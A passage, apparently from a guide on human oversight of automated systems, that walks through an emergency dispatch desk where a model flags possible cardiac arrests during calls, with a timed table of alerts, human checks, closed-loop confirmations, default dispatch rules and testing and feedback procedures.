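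Adding indicators to show that a system is working conflicts with the effort to have fewer indicators. An indicator doesn't help if the official stops looking at it, so it should be part of something she already uses. The more a machine does alone, the more practice its human backup needs, so some of the time saved has to go into training. Managers who leave out that training will overestimate how much time automation saves.

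### One emergency dispatch desk

An emergency dispatch desk can combine most of these practices. Suppose a woman calls because her husband has collapsed. A learned model analyzes the call audio while the dispatcher listens, and estimates the chance of a cardiac arrest. The times below are illustrative and are counted from when the model's estimate passes the alert threshold.

| Seconds | What happens | Practice |
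|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The caller's words appear on the dispatcher's screen as she speaks | Visible sign of working |
| Before 0 | The dispatcher repeats the address and the caller confirms it | Closed-loop message |
| Before 0 | The caller says her husband is unconscious, and the software sends the nearest ambulance | Machine acts alone under set conditions |
| 0 | The estimate passes the threshold, but the software holds back the alert | Time for an independent first answer |
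| 5 | The dispatcher has not chosen a category, so one line appears: "Possible cardiac arrest: caller says he is gasping" | A single alert with its reason |
| 5–14 | She reads it, asks whether his chest is rising normally, and hears that it isn't | Human check |
| 15 | She orders the cardiac-arrest response, which adds a vehicle with a physician | Human ruling |
| 15–18 | The screen shows the response, the vehicles and the address, and she confirms them with one key | Closed-loop message naming the ruling |
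| 18 | She starts giving instructions for chest compressions | |
| 18–30 | A colleague reads the order to the physician's crew, who repeat it and set off | Closed-loop message |

In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest about 20 seconds after an alert, so 15 seconds is optimistic but plausible. The practices take about eight seconds of the dispatcher's time after the threshold, five for the delayed alert and three for the confirmation. Sending the first ambulance early should more than make up for that. It is also the easiest step to justify, because the condition is simple and the ambulance can turn back.

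If the dispatcher has neither accepted nor rejected the alert by second 20, the software sends the full response itself. She can cancel it later, but the software cannot cancel a response that she has ordered, so this precedence rule favours sending help. Her silence also counts as consent, which is dangerous when an action is irreversible but tolerable here because the usual error is a wasted journey. About four in five of the Copenhagen alerts were false, so if she leaves 100 typical alerts unanswered, the default sends roughly 80 needless responses and 20 necessary ones. The centre should switch the default off when only one physician is free, since *N* in the formula is then no longer small.

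When the transcript stops, the dispatcher takes over with a printed list of questions. She practises this every few months in drills that include a failure without an alarm. If the transcript is running and no alert appears, she still asks whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, because the model misses some cardiac arrests.

Before the desk opens, the centre tests dispatchers and software together on recorded calls. Some calls involve cardiac arrests that the model detects, some involve arrests that it misses, and others trigger a confident alert for a patient who has only fainted. The testers report the time and the proportion of correct responses separately for each group. If dispatchers do worse with the false alert than with no software, the centre can show them the caller's words without the model's verdict and test again. It could then introduce the desk as a trial, using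 the full arrangement for randomly chosen calls.

A few weeks after each alert, the dispatcher gets a short note saying what the hospital found, whether or not she followed the alert. The centre then updates its counts of overrides that corrected an error and overrides that caused one. When the supplier replaces the model, the centre repeats the test and starts new counts.
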